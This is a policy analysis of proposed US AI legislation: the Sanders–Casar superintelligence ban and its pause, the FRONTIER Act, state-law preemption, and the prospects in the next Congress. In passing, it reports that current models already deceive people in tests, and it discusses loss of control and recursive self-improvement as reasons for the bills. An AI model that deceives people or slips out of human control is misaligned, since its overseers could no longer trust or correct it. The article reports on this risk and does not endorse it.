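Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar designed their bill around the risk of losing control of AI. It would permanently prohibit building or deploying superintelligence, defined as any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or is able to destroy or disempower humanity. Their first outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar. It covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which might have included chatbots already on sale. The final wording is narrower, but it doesn't specify whether the AI has to exceed an average person or the best specialists, which is far harder.

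The bill also prohibits systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This clause might take effect sooner than the ban on superintelligence, because current models already deceive people in tests. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI. A sensible regulator presumably wouldn't apply the clause to an ordinary chatbot's lies, but a strict one could use it against most of the industry.

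The temporary pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about fifty times that many. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build advanced AI and federal approval before deploying it.

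How the pause ends depends heavily on who is president. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the agency took a year to open and the Senate took three years to confirm a director. A president who disliked the new department could leave its posts empty and so prolong a pause he opposed. One who wanted to end the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules.

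Under the bill, company decision-makers and individuals outside companies could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, and the department could have dangerous systems disconnected or disabled, according to Tom's Guide. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. There is a case for penalties this severe, because fines that a rich company could treat as a business expense would hardly deter a race for superintelligence. The case would be stronger if the law made clear which systems it forbids.

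The bill's advantage over the FRONTIER Act is that officials wouldn't have to prove a disaster was close before acting. Its main weakness is that the pause would apply in the United States whether or not China joined. The bill would require the government to seek an international ban, but Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause without one. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but didn't endorse the ban.

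Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, plans a narrower one that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist. Sanders had earlier introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed safety laws. The U.S. Senate (2026) sent it to committee in March.

### Why state laws hold up a federal one

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Most AI companies and many Republicans want any federal AI law to include it, while safety groups and many Democrats refuse to give up state protections for weaker national ones. A federal bill therefore loses votes whether or not it preempts state laws.

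In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan offered a compromise draft that would have overridden for three years state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using them. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a maximum instead of a minimum. His group had already run advertisements against it in Trahan's home state (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

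The FRONTIER Act itself is more limited. It would stop states from adding their own duties on frontier developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Its drafters had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Trahan's November version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte, her main Republican partner, has not agreed to the change, so she may lose his support in winning back the safety groups.

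The best argument for a single standard is that a company can't train a separate model for each state. If California demanded something unworkable, it would in effect make law for the whole country, and voters in Ohio would have had no say. A federal minimum standard doesn't solve this, because the strictest state would still decide for everyone.

State laws on frontier safety hardly form the patchwork that companies complain about. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a company that complies with one already meets much of what the other requires. Federal preemption would mostly restrict laws that states haven't passed yet. Congress has passed no frontier safety law, so states have some reason to doubt that it would update one quickly when the technology changed.

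### The case against new rules

Trump has resisted regulation, arguing that it would help China and endanger an industry that supports the stock market. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He has also encouraged "self-policing" within the industry, the Associated Press reported. The administration's legislative plan for Congress would create no new regulator and would override state laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. The plan covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, but none of those headings covers loss of control.

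Market-minded critics have a stronger case than those who cite the race with China. Legislators who write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months will probably regulate the wrong thing, and compliance costs fall hardest on firms without large legal departments. Rules can also keep companies from making new products, and nobody campaigns for an app or a medicine that was never made. Economists who studied Europe's 2018 privacy law found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after it took effect, and that new ones arrived at roughly half the earlier rate.

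These critics add that existing law applies to AI. Hacking and fraud are crimes whatever software the criminal uses, injured people can sue, and regulators of medicine and aviation know their fields. In September, the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI, Forkast reports. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem."

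This is good advice for most uses of AI. A medical regulator should judge an AI that reads X-rays, and a small company that adapts someone else's model shouldn't need a licence. The advice works less well for frontier training, because no existing agency is responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to use it for. The privacy law is also an imperfect comparison, because it covered almost every business with European customers, while the FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

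Lawsuits are a weak deterrent against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Congress faced a milder form of this problem in 1957, when insurers wouldn't cover the worst accident a nuclear plant might have. It capped the owners' liability, and the government relied on licences and inspections to prevent accidents. Critics of regulation can fairly reply that America later built far fewer reactors than it might have, and burned more coal as a result. That is a reason to write the rules carefully and review them often, but it doesn't show that lawsuits could replace regulation.

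### What the new Congress changes

The bills now before Congress will lapse in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a new Congress that will be more receptive. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new majorities will decide which bills get hearings and votes, and their committee chairs can summon executives and demand documents. Even without a new law, that could reveal a good deal about safety incidents that companies would rather keep private.

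Some Republicans are also interested. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and a new cross-party caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members. But Democrats disagree on preemption and on whether AI needs its own committee. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against a special House panel because it would take work away from their committees.

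The Democrats' majorities aren't large enough to pass whatever they like. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to help. If Trump then vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House, including up to 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including up to 11. A ban on superintelligence has almost no chance of getting that much support. An audit law might get it, especially as part of a bill that Congress feels it has to pass. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

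A veto isn't certain either. Trump has signed an accord that allows for future regulation and has promised "joint guardrails" with Xi. Companies may also press him to accept a federal law if states keep passing their own. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and each new state law makes a single national standard more valuable to the industry. Nat Purser, who works for a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress".

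Even if Congress overrode a veto, enforcement would depend on Trump's appointees. The FRONTIER Act permits but doesn't require the commerce secretary to suspend a dangerous model, and it makes suspension the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. An administration that considers the danger a hoax could leave that power unused until January 2029. State attorneys general could sue a company for failing to publish a report, but they couldn't stop its training run.
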